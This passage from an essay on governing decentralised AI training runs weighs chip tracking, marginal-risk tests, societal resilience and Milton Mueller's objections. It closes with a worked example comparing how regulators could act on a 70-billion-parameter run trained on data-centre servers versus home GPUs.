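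Finding a problem in an open run doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. A researcher who discovers a dangerous ability halfway through can warn the public and ask contributors to leave, but contributors may disagree or ignore the warning. A regulator needs legal authority over someone who can stop the run, such as the organiser or the company that stores the updates.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

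Kryś and colleagues support calls for more research on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. For example, software companies could use the best models to find and fix security flaws before weaker, freely available models can find them. This places no burden on small AI developers and helps regardless of who trained the dangerous model.

It works only if defenders have enough time. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable software, and open models can exploit it after one, the hospitals will be exposed for a year. Some dangers may also have no affordable defence.

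### Restriction, marginal risk and Mueller's objection

Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now so that they can restrain AI development later if they need to. Governments may be unable to reverse the wide spread of chips or the publication of a dangerous model. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments that wait for a clear warning could act too late.

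The strongest objection to these measures is that they have drawbacks now, while community runs may never become dangerous. If governments make it hard for small groups to own chips, they also strengthen the few companies that control most of the supply.

Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether decentralizing AI is good or bad. Their test of marginal risk, or added danger, would protect harmless projects from rules designed for much more capable models.

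But small increases can add up. Suppose a freely available model can do 60 of the 100 tasks needed for a serious cyberattack, and each new release can do two more. Every release looks acceptable because it adds little danger compared with the one before, but the 20th can do all 100 tasks. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that AI shouldn't be governed as a separate technology, because "AI" is a label for many uses of computing. To control it, governments would have to control chips, networks, data, cloud services and software, which could restrict free expression and concentrate power. The Internet Governance Project similarly argues that an effective pause in AI development would require "systematic surveillance and control" of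 computing worldwide, and that rival governments wouldn't trust each other enough to agree to one. Its *AI Governance Workshop Summary* (2024) also questions whether more computing power means more danger, since computing power has grown exponentially for more than 50 years.

Supporters of compute governance can reply that they want to control only a small part of computing. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* puts the chips concerned at 0.00026 per cent of all chips produced, or about one in 400,000. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues accept in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that such controls can threaten civil liberties and don't suit every problem. Governments that distrust each other can still agree to inspections. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year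 from 2011 to 2022.

This is a good reply as long as dangerous training needs specialised chips. If networks of gaming computers could do it, governments would have to monitor people's homes, and Mueller's objection would be much stronger. Barnett also expects compute governance to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### A 70-billion-parameter example

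Suppose a community group trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens and plans to publish the weights. The group's founder is publicly known, and 20 universities and companies each contribute a data-centre server with eight B200 GPUs. The run takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations and would last about 12 weeks at the speed of Covenant's nodes.

If the same founder used home GPUs instead, the group would need roughly 1,000 machines connected at all times, or 3,000 if each was available for eight hours a day, based on Pluralis-8B's speed. It would probably need more, because Pluralis-8B also used data-centre cards. The table shows how the measures would apply to each version.

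| Measure | 20 data-centre contributors | Thousands of home GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Identify contributors who rent their servers | Miss nearly everyone |
| Chip tracking | Could locate all 160 GPUs if they had the necessary software | Would have to include gaming cards |
| MIRI's cluster limits | Every server has to be registered | A 24-gigabyte card has about a fiftieth of the memory limit |
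| Duties on the organiser | Apply to the founder | Still apply to the founder |
| Testing before release | Contributors already have full copies | Easier, because each contributor has only part of the model |
| Preparing society | Helps | Helps equally |

An authority could contact all 20 contributors within a day. But cloud companies probably wouldn't raise a warning based on compute alone. If they set the warning at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, or 10²⁴ operations, the whole run would fall below it. Like Covenant-72B, the run is large enough only for the EU's lighter duties.

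If contributors use home GPUs, contacting all of them would be slow and intrusive, and hard to justify for a model no more capable than Covenant-72B. The authority would do better to contact the founder and whoever runs the admission service or combines the updates. If the founder was anonymous and the nodes organised everything themselves, the authority would have nobody obvious to contact. It could warn the public and help people prepare for the model's release, but would have little chance of stopping the run.
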